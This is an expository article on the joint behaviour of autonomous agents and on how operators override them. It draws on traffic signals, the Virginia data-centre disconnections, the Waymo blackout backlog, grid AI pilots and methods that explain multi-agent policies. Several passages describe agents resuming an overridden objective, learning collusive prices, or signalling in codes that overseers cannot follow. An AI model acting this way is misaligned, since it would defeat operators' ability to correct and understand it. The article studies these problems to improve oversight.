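# Understanding the Joint Behaviour of Autonomous Agents and Overriding Their Standing Objectives

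## Agents, joint behaviour and standing objectives

In engineering, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards an objective without step-by-step human instruction. Power grids, road networks and computer systems now hold many agents, and each one's actions change the conditions the others face. Agents that affect one another form a multi-agent system, and what they do in combination is their joint behaviour. Joint behaviour can include effects that cannot be seen in any single agent's rules. For example, data centres in Virginia have disconnected from the grid together, and driverless cars stalled together during a blackout in San Francisco. The operator, who is responsible for supervising the agents while they run, has to understand what the group is doing and sometimes has to make it do something else. An operator who misunderstands the group's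 behaviour may override the wrong agent or act too late.

### Ten signals on one road

Suppose a main road has ten traffic signals in a row, each controlled by its own agent. Every few seconds, each agent counts the cars waiting at its junction and picks one of four settings: green for the main road, green for the side street, green for turning traffic, or red all round so that people can cross. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A policy can be one line of code, such as "give green to the longest queue", or a neural network whose choices nobody can explain just by reading it. The joint policy is the combination of all ten agents' policies.

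*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that most language-model agents share. These agents use a large language model to plan and to call software tools over many steps. The agent observes, reasons, acts, updates its memory and repeats the loop until some condition ends the run. When several agents share an environment, one agent's actions become another's observations. Traffic signals also interact this way, through cars rather than messages. When signal 3 turns green, a group of cars sets off, and half a minute later signal 4 counts the queue they form.

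Each agent on this road chooses its own setting from its local observations, and no central computer chooses all ten together. Engineers call this decentralised execution. It is quick, and one broken cable does not darken the whole road. But nobody decides the joint action, meaning all ten settings at a given moment, and there is no record of a reason for it.

Suppose every signal gives green to its longest queue. Cars from signal 3 reach signal 4 while signal 4 is still clearing a longer queue from its side street, and they queue back through junction 3. Signal 3 then counts a long main-road queue that cannot move, so it keeps the main road at green and its side street gets no green. Both agents are working as their designer intended, and a line-by-line reading of either policy would turn up nothing about blocking a junction.

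A standing objective is a goal that an agent keeps pursuing by default until something changes it. Each signal here has the standing objective of keeping waiting times short. An override is a human instruction or preset rule that stops an agent, replaces its task or lowers the priority of its standing objective.

### Why nobody can check every combination

If m agents have k actions each, the group has k^m joint actions. Ten signals with four settings each have 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. An inspector checking one combination per second without a break would need about twelve days, or about seven weeks with an eleventh signal.

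That count covers a single moment. A policy specifies an action for every situation the agent can meet, so there are far more possible policies. If each signal distinguishes just eight traffic conditions, it has 4^8 = 65,536 possible policies, and the road as a whole has about 1.5 × 10^48 joint policies.

These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. If the signals had no effect on one another, an inspector could check each setting of each signal on its own, which would take forty checks. If each signal affected only the ones next to it, there would be 64 combinations to check for each of the eight inner signals and 16 for each of the two end signals. An inspector could check all 544 in an afternoon. But a queue at signal 4 reaches signal 3 at once and signal 2 a few minutes later, so the longer traffic runs, the more signals an inspector has to consider together. Most of the million combinations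 will also never occur on a real road, but nobody can say beforehand which ones will.

### Policies that come from training

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy instead of having a programmer write it. The agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and after each one it receives a number called the reward. For a traffic signal, this might be minus the number of cars waiting. The learning procedure then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. After enough rounds the policy scores well, but the designer often cannot say why it picks one setting over another. Training all ten signals at the same time adds a complication, because signal 4 adapts to the behaviour of signal 3 while that behaviour is still changing.

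Many of these methods work with Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on, with later rewards counting for a little less than immediate ones. Once the agent has good estimates, its policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value. It learns by making a small correction after each step, replacing Q(s, a) with Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where r is the reward it just received, s′ the new situation, max Q(s′, a′) the value of the best action available there, γ the discount on future rewards and α the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate for "main road green" is −40, the reward is −5, the best next value is −30, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new target is −5 + 0.9 × (−30) = −32, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from −40 to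 −39.2. Whether an interruption, an override that arrives while the agent is learning or acting, has a lasting effect on these estimates depends on the learning rule.

### Stopping, replacing, demoting

When an operator overrides an agent by stopping it, the safety of the stop depends on the state in which it leaves the equipment, so the designer has to settle that state in advance. If the operator switches signal 4 to flashing red, its agent no longer chooses anything, but cars keep arriving at the junction, and signals 3 and 5 continue with policies that assume signal 4 is working normally.

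When an ambulance is coming, the operator replaces the task of signals 2 to 7 so that they ignore waiting times and hold the main road at green. This works only if the agents can take a new goal, and someone must also specify when the old one resumes.

The remaining kind of override keeps the task but lowers its priority. During an evacuation, for example, traffic signals should keep limiting delay as long as the main road keeps moving. Operators probably want this kind most often, and it is the hardest to specify. If the operator cuts the weight of each car waiting on a side street to a tenth, fifty cars there count as five and still get a green light whenever only four are waiting on the main road. A strict ranking would prevent this, but the side street would then get a green light only when the main road was empty, which might never happen on the day of an evacuation.

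### The steps of an override

Pressing the button comes about halfway through an override. For one to work:

1. The operator notices that something is wrong, although all ten signals report normal operation.
2. The operator understands the cause. The jam is at junction 3; the signal to change is number 4.
3. The operator decides what kind of override to use, and on which agents.
4. The operator sends the command.
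5. The agents receive it, over a network that may itself be in trouble.
6. The agents change course. A policy from training may have no input for the new instruction, and there is a separate body of theory on whether an agent has any reason to accept correction, a disposition known as corrigibility.
7. The agents do not drift back to the old objective.

Power engineers have a scheme for what human operators do. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account of a 2026 panel of grid specialists, describes the version that the Electric Power Research Institute uses. Operators interpret alarms and forecasts, choose among options, then act by switching equipment or changing the output of power stations, and they keep manual control throughout. The scheme ends when the operator acts. That is reasonable for most grid equipment, since a switch has no standing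 objective to return to, but with agents three more steps follow the operator's action.

Delays and failures both add up along the chain. If each of the seven steps succeeded 95 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the override would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The assumption of independence probably doesn't hold, because a power failure that disables the operator's sensors may well also cut the link that carries the command.

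An agent can drift back to its old objective without disobeying an override. Webinar slides from the same institute (EPRI, 2026) present Raphson, an experimental assistant for grid studies that can run an agent in a loop. The agent works until it has filled a set amount of its context window, the text that a language model can take in at once. Then a new pass starts from the latest files, with the same objective. Stopping the agent mid-pass would end only that pass. The next pass would take up the old objective again unless the override also changed the objective stored in the loop.

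### What is at work in infrastructure now

Most of the automation that acts on a power grid without human approval for each action is old and fairly simple. Protective relays measure current and voltage and disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady. Road signals that adapt their timing to traffic have also been in use for decades. An engineer can read the rules that most of these devices follow, but their joint behaviour can still surprise the engineer.

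Newer systems based on machine learning mostly give advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes them as decision support, meaning that they make recommendations and people decide. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding more, including tools to support operators in real time. Larson's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (2026) gives the two utilities' own figures for savings, which are $20 million from better dispatch (the choice of which power stations run, and how hard) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. The difficulty of checking AI systems is an obstacle to wider use. An expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) thinks most utilities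 could not retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them.

The California ISO (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, has gone further than most grid operators in using AI agents. It also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, for which it receives more than 500 requests a day to take generators out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 year in review* lists a pilot that used AI to manage such outages. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, staff were testing the pilot's four agents one at a time in July 2025 because they wanted to find errors before combining them. The system is now live. One agent writes nightly reports on the next day's outages, another answers questions about procedures with citations, a third monitors critical outages and raises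 alerts, and others combine these functions.

Khuhro says the agents check about 500 requests each night in under eight minutes, whereas a day's outages take roughly 40 hours of analysts' time. The comparison slightly overstates the saving, since the agents check and flag requests but human reviewers still make the final decisions. The account also includes no figure for dangerous outages that the agents missed. When the audience raised such misses, the panel's answer was to benchmark against classical methods and keep people as a second line of defence. Unlike the ten signals, this multi-agent system has a central orchestrator through which the agents share what they know, so an operator has one obvious place to look. A small error in one agent's output can still spread to the rest, a risk that Al-Refai and colleagues associate with multi-agent designs in general.

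Language-model agents that would choose the control actions themselves are at the prototype stage. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among five agents. The first lists the violations in a network, such as overloaded lines or voltages outside their limits. A planner proposes remedies, and an executor tries them on a simulated copy of the network. A validator undoes any plan that fails to help, and a summariser explains the result. The cycle repeats until the violations are gone or it reaches a set limit. The largest test network had 69 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect), and the hardest scenario had 29 violations at once.

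The system solved every scenario with four of the six language models used as planner. With the two smallest models, it solved 63 and 44 per cent. The weaker of these hardly ever cut customers' supply, which may be why it failed when milder remedies were not enough. Zhang and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and leave the comparison with conventional optimisation software for later. One of the planner's three remedies is to place a battery at a bus of its choice, which would require a construction project on most real networks.

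GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses agents to pass engineers' questions to conventional solvers and explain the answers, but it does not control anything. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) asked six models to find the five most critical lines in a standard 118-bus network. Five models gave the same lines, with a worst overload of 137 per cent. The sixth replaced one of those lines with another and reported a worst overload of 165 per cent. Either the five models missed the worst case or the sixth was wrong. The experiment had no reference answer to show which, although running the solver on every line in turn should produce one.

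*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, notes that language models write correct and incorrect numbers with the same confidence and in the same format, so an operator cannot tell them apart from the wording. It recommends having trusted tools produce every number and testing the result against physical limits before an operator sees it. GridMind already takes its numbers from solvers, but a sample run still reported a converged solution in which generation fell about 374 megawatts short of demand. The agent flagged the gap, suggested possible causes and recommended checks, such as verifying how the solver had scaled the load.

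Agents could also help with grid studies, which are simulations that test whether a network can withstand a failure or a change of plan. This use is more modest and perhaps nearer. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) connected language-model agents to the in-house simulator of the French grid company RTE. A planning agent breaks a request into steps, a person approves the plan, and executor agents run it. In preliminary tests on textbook grids and real-size French ones, the agents loaded a network, simulated the loss of single components and retrieved the limit violations. Picault and Goubet have not yet reported measured success rates. Before any operational use, they want reliable recovery from errors over long studies, audit logs, and explicit human approval of critical actions. They also want to restrict the agents' tools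 according to each user's role, so that grid operation staff could not alter the structure of the network through an agent meant for planners.

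## Two infrastructure events that operators did not foresee

Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, and each one protects its own equipment. When the grid voltage dips, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over within a fraction of a second and keeps the computers running, usually from batteries. If the dip lasts, the site starts its own generators. This works well for a single building. But three times since July 2024, dozens of data centres have disconnected from the grid at the same time after a fault on one power line, and grid operators had no warning and no way to stop them.

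### July 2024: the count reaches three

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that diverts surges to earth) failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, published the sequence of events to the millisecond in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025).

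Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a lightning strike or a branch that falls clear. The breakers at each end of the line therefore open to cut the current, then close again in case the fault has gone, which engineers call automatic reclosing. This fault was permanent, so every attempt reconnected the short circuit. Both ends reclosed simultaneously half a second after the first fault, and then each end made two more attempts at its own times. The surrounding area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds, with the voltage falling to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The protection on the line cleared all six faults correctly.

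Meanwhile, customers' own controls disconnected about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand, all of it from data centres. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a set of NERC slides, lists about 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations, with individual losses between 2 and 85 MW. The average loss was around 25 MW, which a grid operator would hardly notice from one site.

The dips alone did not explain why the demand took hours to return. A battery UPS carries the load during a dip and normally returns it to the grid when the voltage recovers, so most of the demand should have come back within seconds. Some sites have a rotary UPS, in which a flywheel carries the load until a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch these back by hand. But the investigators suspected another cause. On a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, they learned that some data centres count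 voltage disturbances. If the count reaches a limit within a set time, typically three in one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it manually.

About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW disconnected at the third dip, 15.9 seconds after the first. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the counters and the reclosing sequence. Any three successive dips among the last four span 60.4 seconds, so on their own they would not have tripped a counter set to trip at three dips in a minute. If the second round of reclosing attempts had started about 45 seconds later, a counter with that setting would never have reached three. Sites with stricter settings or a rotary UPS would still have disconnected.

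The reclosing controls and the counters each worked as intended, as at the blocked junction on the road with ten signals. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Protection engineers normally grade their devices so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the others wait. Data-centre companies had copied reference designs from one campus to the next, which left thousands of nearly identical devices side by side with no grading between them.

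When a grid suddenly loses demand, generators briefly produce more than customers use, so the frequency rises. In this case it rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage also rises because the lines carry less power. It reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks, which hold voltage up, to bring it down. Neither rise was dangerous, but NERC was worried that planners had prepared for the loss of large power stations and had no comparable plan for losing this much demand at once.

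It happened again on 17 February 2025. Roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power together after a fault on a high-voltage line, according to *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026). The data centres had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

### July 2026: two waves

The mechanism was public knowledge by the summer of 2026, but a much larger event still happened. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its sleeve. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of Dominion Energy, the local utility, and of PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia. The apparent cause was overheating from badly tightened bolts. The breakers again cleared each fault correctly, and the line's reclosing followed almost the same timetable as in 2024.

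| Seconds after the first fault | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reclosing attempt | 0.5 | within about a second |
| Second attempt, one end | 15.9 | 16 |
| Second attempt, other end | 21.3 | 21 |
| Third attempt, one end | 76.2 | 76 |
| Third attempt, other end | 81.7 | 81 |

In Dominion's timeline, the first loss of load, 2,970 MW, came at 24 seconds, shortly after the second round of attempts. That would fit counters set to three, but the preliminary findings do not list counters as a cause. The only probable cause given for the transfer is how the sites respond to abnormal voltage.

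A second wave of disconnections, totalling 1,099 MW, followed 67 seconds after the first. According to PJM, the voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, and the high voltage caused others to disconnect. Dominion's timeline supports this account, because it shows a capacitor bank disconnecting in the same second as the second wave, and such banks trip when the voltage is too high. But the last two attempts to reconnect the line came 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave, so further voltage dips may also have contributed. The cause matters for the remedy, because a ban on counters would not prevent disconnections caused by high voltage.

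Frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, an increase about twice that of 2024. PJM told power stations to produce less and restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, well under the 30 the standard allows. The data centres returned within half an hour.

Published figures for the size of the loss differ, mostly because they measure different things. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW. Demand across the whole PJM grid fell by 3,779 MW, or 3.8 per cent, which PJM rounds to 3,800. Demand in Dominion's zone fell by 3,869 MW, which is probably the source of the "nearly 3.9 GW" in a later PJM announcement. A net fall can be smaller than the sum of the waves if some sites came back between them or other customers used more. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 MW, which matches the first wave alone.

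PJM's and Dominion's timestamps also conflict. PJM's readings show the full 3,779 MW gone by 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline. The explanation of the second wave should be considered provisional until someone reconciles the two records.

### What NERC has required since

On the day of the July 2026 event, no NERC reliability standard applied to data centres. NERC had sent grid companies recommendations in 2025, and the companies' answers showed that most lacked adequate procedures for this kind of load. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "Essential Actions". Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

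Several of the actions concern information that operators lacked in 2024. Planners should collect each site's UPS and protection settings and include them in their simulations. Grid companies should install fault recorders at data centres and, where possible, test a new site at 10 per cent above and below normal voltage while its computers are running. They should also review their studies when a site changes its settings or its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. The last action is for grid operators to set up communication with data centres and send them instructions before an emergency develops.

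On 16 July, six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file its first binding standards for computational loads by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The first set passed its final industry ballot in October. According to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026), these standards would cover sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

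NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and the data that planners need. They do not require a data centre to ride through a voltage dip, that is, to stay connected until the voltage recovers. Wharton expects NERC's ride-through standard in 2027. Texas has had such rules in force since 1 August 2026, and a draft NERC white paper recommends them as the starting point for the rest of the continent.

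PJM decided not to wait, and on 16 November it filed ride-through rules (PJM, 2026) that would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year or more to comply. An earlier version, PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), would require a site to stay connected for at least a quarter of a second when the voltage falls below half of normal, nearly four times as long as the longest dip of July 2024. The site would have to return to 90 per cent of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It would also have to keep drawing its usual power for up to a second when the voltage is 10 to 20 per cent above normal.

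The draft bans schemes that disconnect a site based only on the number of dips. A site whose equipment cannot do without such a scheme must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The reclosing sequences of 2024 and 2026 each produced six dips in just over 80 seconds, so they fall within that limit. A line that makes more reclosing attempts could still trip a counter, so someone has to keep comparing the utility's settings with the site's. Savalia asks utilities to publish their reclosing settings for this reason. Riding through dips also lets a disturbance reach further into the building. Some sites only need new settings, but others would need design changes that take years.

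### San Francisco: a queue for confirmation

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark on major roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, describes the event in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also request confirmation of its choice from Waymo's remote staff before it goes. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

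That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests came in a burst that created a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already congested.

An invented example shows how such a backlog forms, since Waymo's account includes no figures for requests, staff or waiting times. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening the cars send about 10 requests a minute, each for its own reasons. Chance typically moves that number by three or four and rarely pushes it above 20, so the staff seem to have plenty of spare capacity. In the blackout every car meets the same problem at the same time, and requests rise to 50 a minute.

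If λ is the number of requests per minute and μ the number the staff can answer, the backlog after t minutes is (λ − μ)t. A car that joins at that point waits (λ − μ)t/μ minutes. Here the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes. If requests then fell to 30 a minute, the staff would need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

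In a real fleet, stopped cars would both slow and speed up the growth of the backlog. A waiting car sends no new requests, so requests arrive more slowly as more cars stop. But stopped cars also make a junction harder for remote staff to judge, so each answer may take longer. If an answer took 40 seconds instead of 30, the staff could handle only 30 requests a minute, and the backlog would grow twice as fast.

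The order in which staff answer the cars matters too. If the car at the head of a jam is eleventh in the queue, staff can answer the ten cars stuck behind it and none of them will move. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, noticed in images from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

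Smith also speculated that the cars had lost wireless communication or rejected the staff's recommendations. Waymo's account suggests overload instead. Delayed responses imply that at least some requests got through and that staff answered them, though Waymo does not describe how it sorted them. Smith also asked, more generally, what a car does while it waits. A slow answer is only a nuisance if the car keeps moving safely or stops out of the way, but if it pauses in a traffic lane, each delay blocks everybody behind it.

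As the blackout went on and city officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended its service and ordered the fleet to pull over and park. It then brought the cars back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. This override replaced the whole fleet's task and required only one decision, whereas confirmation required one for each request. Waymo's account omits how long the cars took to comply and how a car that was already boxed in could pull over.

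After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars a software update with information about regional power failures, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it was revising its confirmation procedures to suit the size of its fleet. In the illustrative queue, a 30 per cent cut in requests would reduce them to 35 a minute, which is fewer than the staff can answer, so no lasting backlog would form. Six extra staff would also prevent a lasting backlog. However, cutting requests also reduces human checks on the cars' decisions in unusual conditions. Waymo published its account within days of the blackout and gave no evidence of how the cars perform with the update.

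### One group without a commander, one with too many questions

Within minutes, PJM told power stations to produce less, but it could not command the data centres, which have separate owners and act on their own settings. The communication link NERC called for would help when trouble builds up slowly, or when thousands of megawatts are about to come back at once. It would not have helped with the disconnections themselves. In 2024 most of the load disconnected within 16 seconds of the first fault, too fast for anyone to find the cause, choose a remedy and telephone 60 sites. At this speed an override has to be a preset rule inside each building. PJM's draft amounts to such a rule. A site must stay connected within certain limits of voltage and time, and beyond them protecting its equipment comes first.

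In the Waymo event, unlike the PJM one, a single company had a command that reached every agent. The bottleneck was the human check on the cars' individual choices. A small staff can handle a large fleet's requests if they arrive independently, which makes such a check look safe. But the staff can't keep up when one event prompts all the agents to send requests at once, which is also when the agents' choices most need checking. More staff would raise the limit, although experiments on operator workload suggest that one person can follow only a limited number of agents.

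Neither group of operators had a good way to act on the whole system while the problem was still small. Waymo may have lacked a rule for when to stop answering cars one by one and send one order to the whole fleet. The Virginia operators did not know how the settings worked together, and after 2024 they lacked the authority to change them.

### From fixed rules to learning agents

The data-centre controls are fixed automation rather than AI, so they are agents only in the broad engineering sense. A counter moves a building to backup power at the third dip by a preset rule. Waymo's cars do drive with learned software, but their jam arose from a confirmation procedure that people had designed and a shortage of people to answer the requests.

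The Virginia events are still useful evidence about groups of agents. Investigators could explain the 2024 loss only after a call with the industry, although the explanation fit in one sentence. The behaviour of a policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no explanation that short, so a similar investigation would probably be harder.

The events don't show whether learning agents would disconnect together more or less often than relays do, and nobody tested this in Virginia. Copies of one trained policy might respond as uniformly as copies of one reference design. But agents trained on a simulated grid with realistic reclosing, and with a penalty for mass disconnection, might learn to wait or to leave at different times.

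*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) looks at learning agents on a grid directly, though only as a thought experiment. It imagines agents at four levels. In each home, agents run the heating, the washing machine, the solar panels and the battery, and an energy manager coordinates them to keep costs down. At the second level, an aggregator pools many homes into a "virtual power plant" that sells their combined flexibility. At the third, agents help the grid's human operators with forecasts, overloaded lines and reserves. At the top, agents trade power and manage congestion across national borders.

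One danger they describe is herding among trading agents. A favourable forecast prompts some agents to buy, which raises the price, and other agents buy because the price is rising. The trade press reports the trend, which attracts still more buyers, until a shock such as a power station failure brings the price down abruptly. If PJM's explanation is right, the second wave in Virginia involved a similar loop, in which the first departures raised the voltage and the higher voltage drove out more sites. The data centres in the first wave were reacting to the same dips, and each would have left even if it had been the only one on the grid. The two patterns call for different remedies, since staggered settings can break up a common reaction but a loop needs something to counteract it. In the market scenario, agents that sell when prices are unusually high do this.

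Darius and colleagues also worry that pricing agents could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. They cite a simulation of competing car-charging companies in which learned prices were moderately collusive. These mechanisms are plausible and have some support from financial markets and simulations, but Darius and colleagues do not estimate how likely they are on a real grid. They also acknowledge that real trading agents may have limits that make them stop following a trend.

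Communication is the part of the scenario that matters most to operators. Agents that train together can develop their own signals, which tend to be sparse and compressed because that is efficient for the task. Researchers have tried to translate these signals with machine translation methods, but the translations sometimes contain invented details. In the scenario, a local fault grows into a wider failure partly because people cannot follow what the agents are coordinating. In 2024, investigators could ask the data-centre owners what their controls were set to do, but the owners of agents that use a private code might not be able to answer such a question.

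## Explaining learned joint policies to people

When nobody can explain why trained agents behave as they do, people can run them many times in a simulator, record their actions, and condense the records into a readable summary. This approach doesn't require access to the agents' neural networks, unlike probing their internal states.

The usual explanation of a single agent's policy is a policy summary, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a limited number of informative sequences of behaviour that give an overview of the policy's strengths and weaknesses. A summary for a group of agents also has to show which agents work together and in what order they do things.

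### One controller that sees everything

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) started with centralised policies, where one controller sees every agent's situation and chooses the joint action. In their main example, a flying robot and two ground robots work in a grid world, moving one square at a time. Rescuing a victim takes the flying robot and a ground robot, removing an obstacle takes both ground robots, and any robot can fight the fire.

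The user first lists features with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. Situations with the same answers count as one state. The software runs the trained policy and counts how often the group moves from one state to another, which gives each move a probability. For three robots, this produced 63 states and 577 possible moves, still too many to read.

The method therefore keeps only the most probable route from the starting state to the completion of every task. A route's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Giving each move with probability p the length −ln p makes the most probable route the shortest, so an ordinary route-finding algorithm can find it. For instance, moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 have a combined probability of 0.45. Their lengths are 0.11 and 0.69, which add up to 0.80, or −ln 0.45. The route in the example had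 eight states. Keeping only the moments when a robot finished a task reduced it to a three-column chart: the flying robot and a ground robot rescue the victim, the ground robots remove the obstacle, and the flying robot fights the fire.

In a survey, 116 participants answered on average 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with such charts and 0.9 with an animation of the same behaviour. However, the charts leave out all of the agents' less frequent behaviour, which is probably what matters most to an operator who wants to prevent another event like those in Virginia.

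A year later, the same researchers let users propose an order of tasks and ask why the robots don't follow it (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023, *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*). Their software searches the recorded states for any route that fits the proposal. If it finds none, it runs the policy again from the most promising states. If it still finds no route, it explains every problem with the plan, for example that the robots have to put out the fire before they can remove the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help with the victim.

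With these explanations, 88 participants correctly judged 3.1 of 4 new plans on average, compared with 0.6 when they used a method adapted from single-agent work. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because the other method's explanation stopped at the first obstacle and nobody could have answered the published sample question without knowing the second. "Impossible" means only that no recorded run fitted the plan. In the experiments, the software added only ten runs of up to 50 steps each before ruling a plan out, so it could wrongly reject something the agents do once in a thousand runs.

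### Agents without a shared clock

Under decentralised execution, nobody records the joint state. Each robot keeps its own log, and without a common clock, the logs don't show whether robot 1 finished its second task before robot 2 finished its first. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use shared tasks to align the logs. They assume that all the agents working on a shared task complete it at the same moment, so its completion marks the same point in time in each of their logs.

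Their summary is a Hasse diagram, a graph of which tasks must precede which. Each node is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow from one node to another means that one task came before the other. Where no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. The software builds the diagram from a single run in four steps:

1. It extracts each agent's task sequence from its log. A reward together with a change in the agent's situation marks a completed task.
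2. It goes through the sequences one agent at a time and creates a node for each new task. If the task already has a node, it adds the agent's name to that node.
3. It draws an arrow to each task from the same agent's previous task, or from an empty start node if the agent had none.
4. It deletes every arrow that a longer chain makes redundant, an operation called transitive reduction.

Suppose three robots repair a street after a storm. They have four tasks: clearing the road, putting out a fire, raising a fallen pole and connecting a cable. Their logs contain these sequences:

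- Robot 1: road, pole
- Robot 2: fire, pole, cable
- Robot 3: road, cable

Robot 1's log produces the chain start → road → pole. Robot 2's log adds a fire node after the start and an arrow from fire to pole. The pole already has a node, so the software adds robot 2's name there, then creates a cable node with an arrow from the pole. Robot 3's log adds its name to the road and cable nodes, plus an arrow from road to cable. The diagram now has six arrows. The one from road to cable is redundant, because the chain road → pole → cable already puts the road first. Deleting it leaves five:

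- start → road (robots 1 and 3) → pole (robots 1 and 2) → cable (robots 2 and 3)
- start → fire (robot 2) → pole

A reader can see at once who worked together and that the cable came last. The diagram leaves the road and the fire unordered because different robots dealt with them and had shared no earlier task. Boggess and colleagues prove that no path through a diagram contradicts the order in any agent's log, and that each agent's whole sequence lies along at least one path.

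Synchronised clocks would show whether the road or the fire came first. Power grids often have them, although PJM's and Dominion's records of the 2026 event conflict. But even perfect timestamps would show only the order of events, not whether it mattered. The arrow from fire to pole also leaves this unclear. Perhaps nobody can raise the pole while the fire burns, or perhaps robot 2 happened to be nearer the fire.

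### "When", "why not" and "what"

A diagram covers one run, while an operator usually wants to know what the agents tend to do. The software therefore simulates many runs, draws a diagram for each, and uses the whole collection to answer three types of question.

With a "when" query, a user asks under what conditions certain agents complete a task, such as "When do robots 1 and 3 clear the road?" In each diagram where these robots clear the road, the software finds the node for that task and marks as uncertain every task that has no chain of arrows to or from it. It then looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the nodes where these robots clear the road from all the other nodes.

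It uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm for that search, a standard way to shorten logical formulas. The algorithm merges cases that differ in a single condition. For example, if the robots connected the cable with the pole up both in daylight and at night, the algorithm drops the daylight condition and keeps the condition that the pole is up. A template turns the remaining conditions into sentences, with "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

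In the street example, every other task is known to come before the cable, so an answer about the cable would contain only "must" conditions, such as that the pole must be up. An answer about the road would include the condition that the fire *may* need to be out.

In a "why not" query, the user describes a situation in which the agents did not do a task, and the software looks for the shortest list of conditions that were met in the successful cases but not in this one. If the user asks why robots 1 and 2 don't raise the pole when only the road is clear, the answer is that the fire must also be out.

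For a "what" query, the software lists the tasks that come directly after a given one, then adds any unordered tasks as possibilities. For example, after the fire is out, the robots raise the pole and *may* also clear the road.

An operator could easily read too much into these answers. "The fire must be out" is based only on logs in which the robots never raised the pole before the fire was out, which doesn't establish that they couldn't. To find out whether they could, someone would have to start a simulation with the pole down, the fire burning and robot 2 standing beside the pole. For "what" queries, the published procedure combines the direct successors from every run into a single list, so a task that followed the fire in one run out of a hundred would be listed among the tasks that "will" come next.

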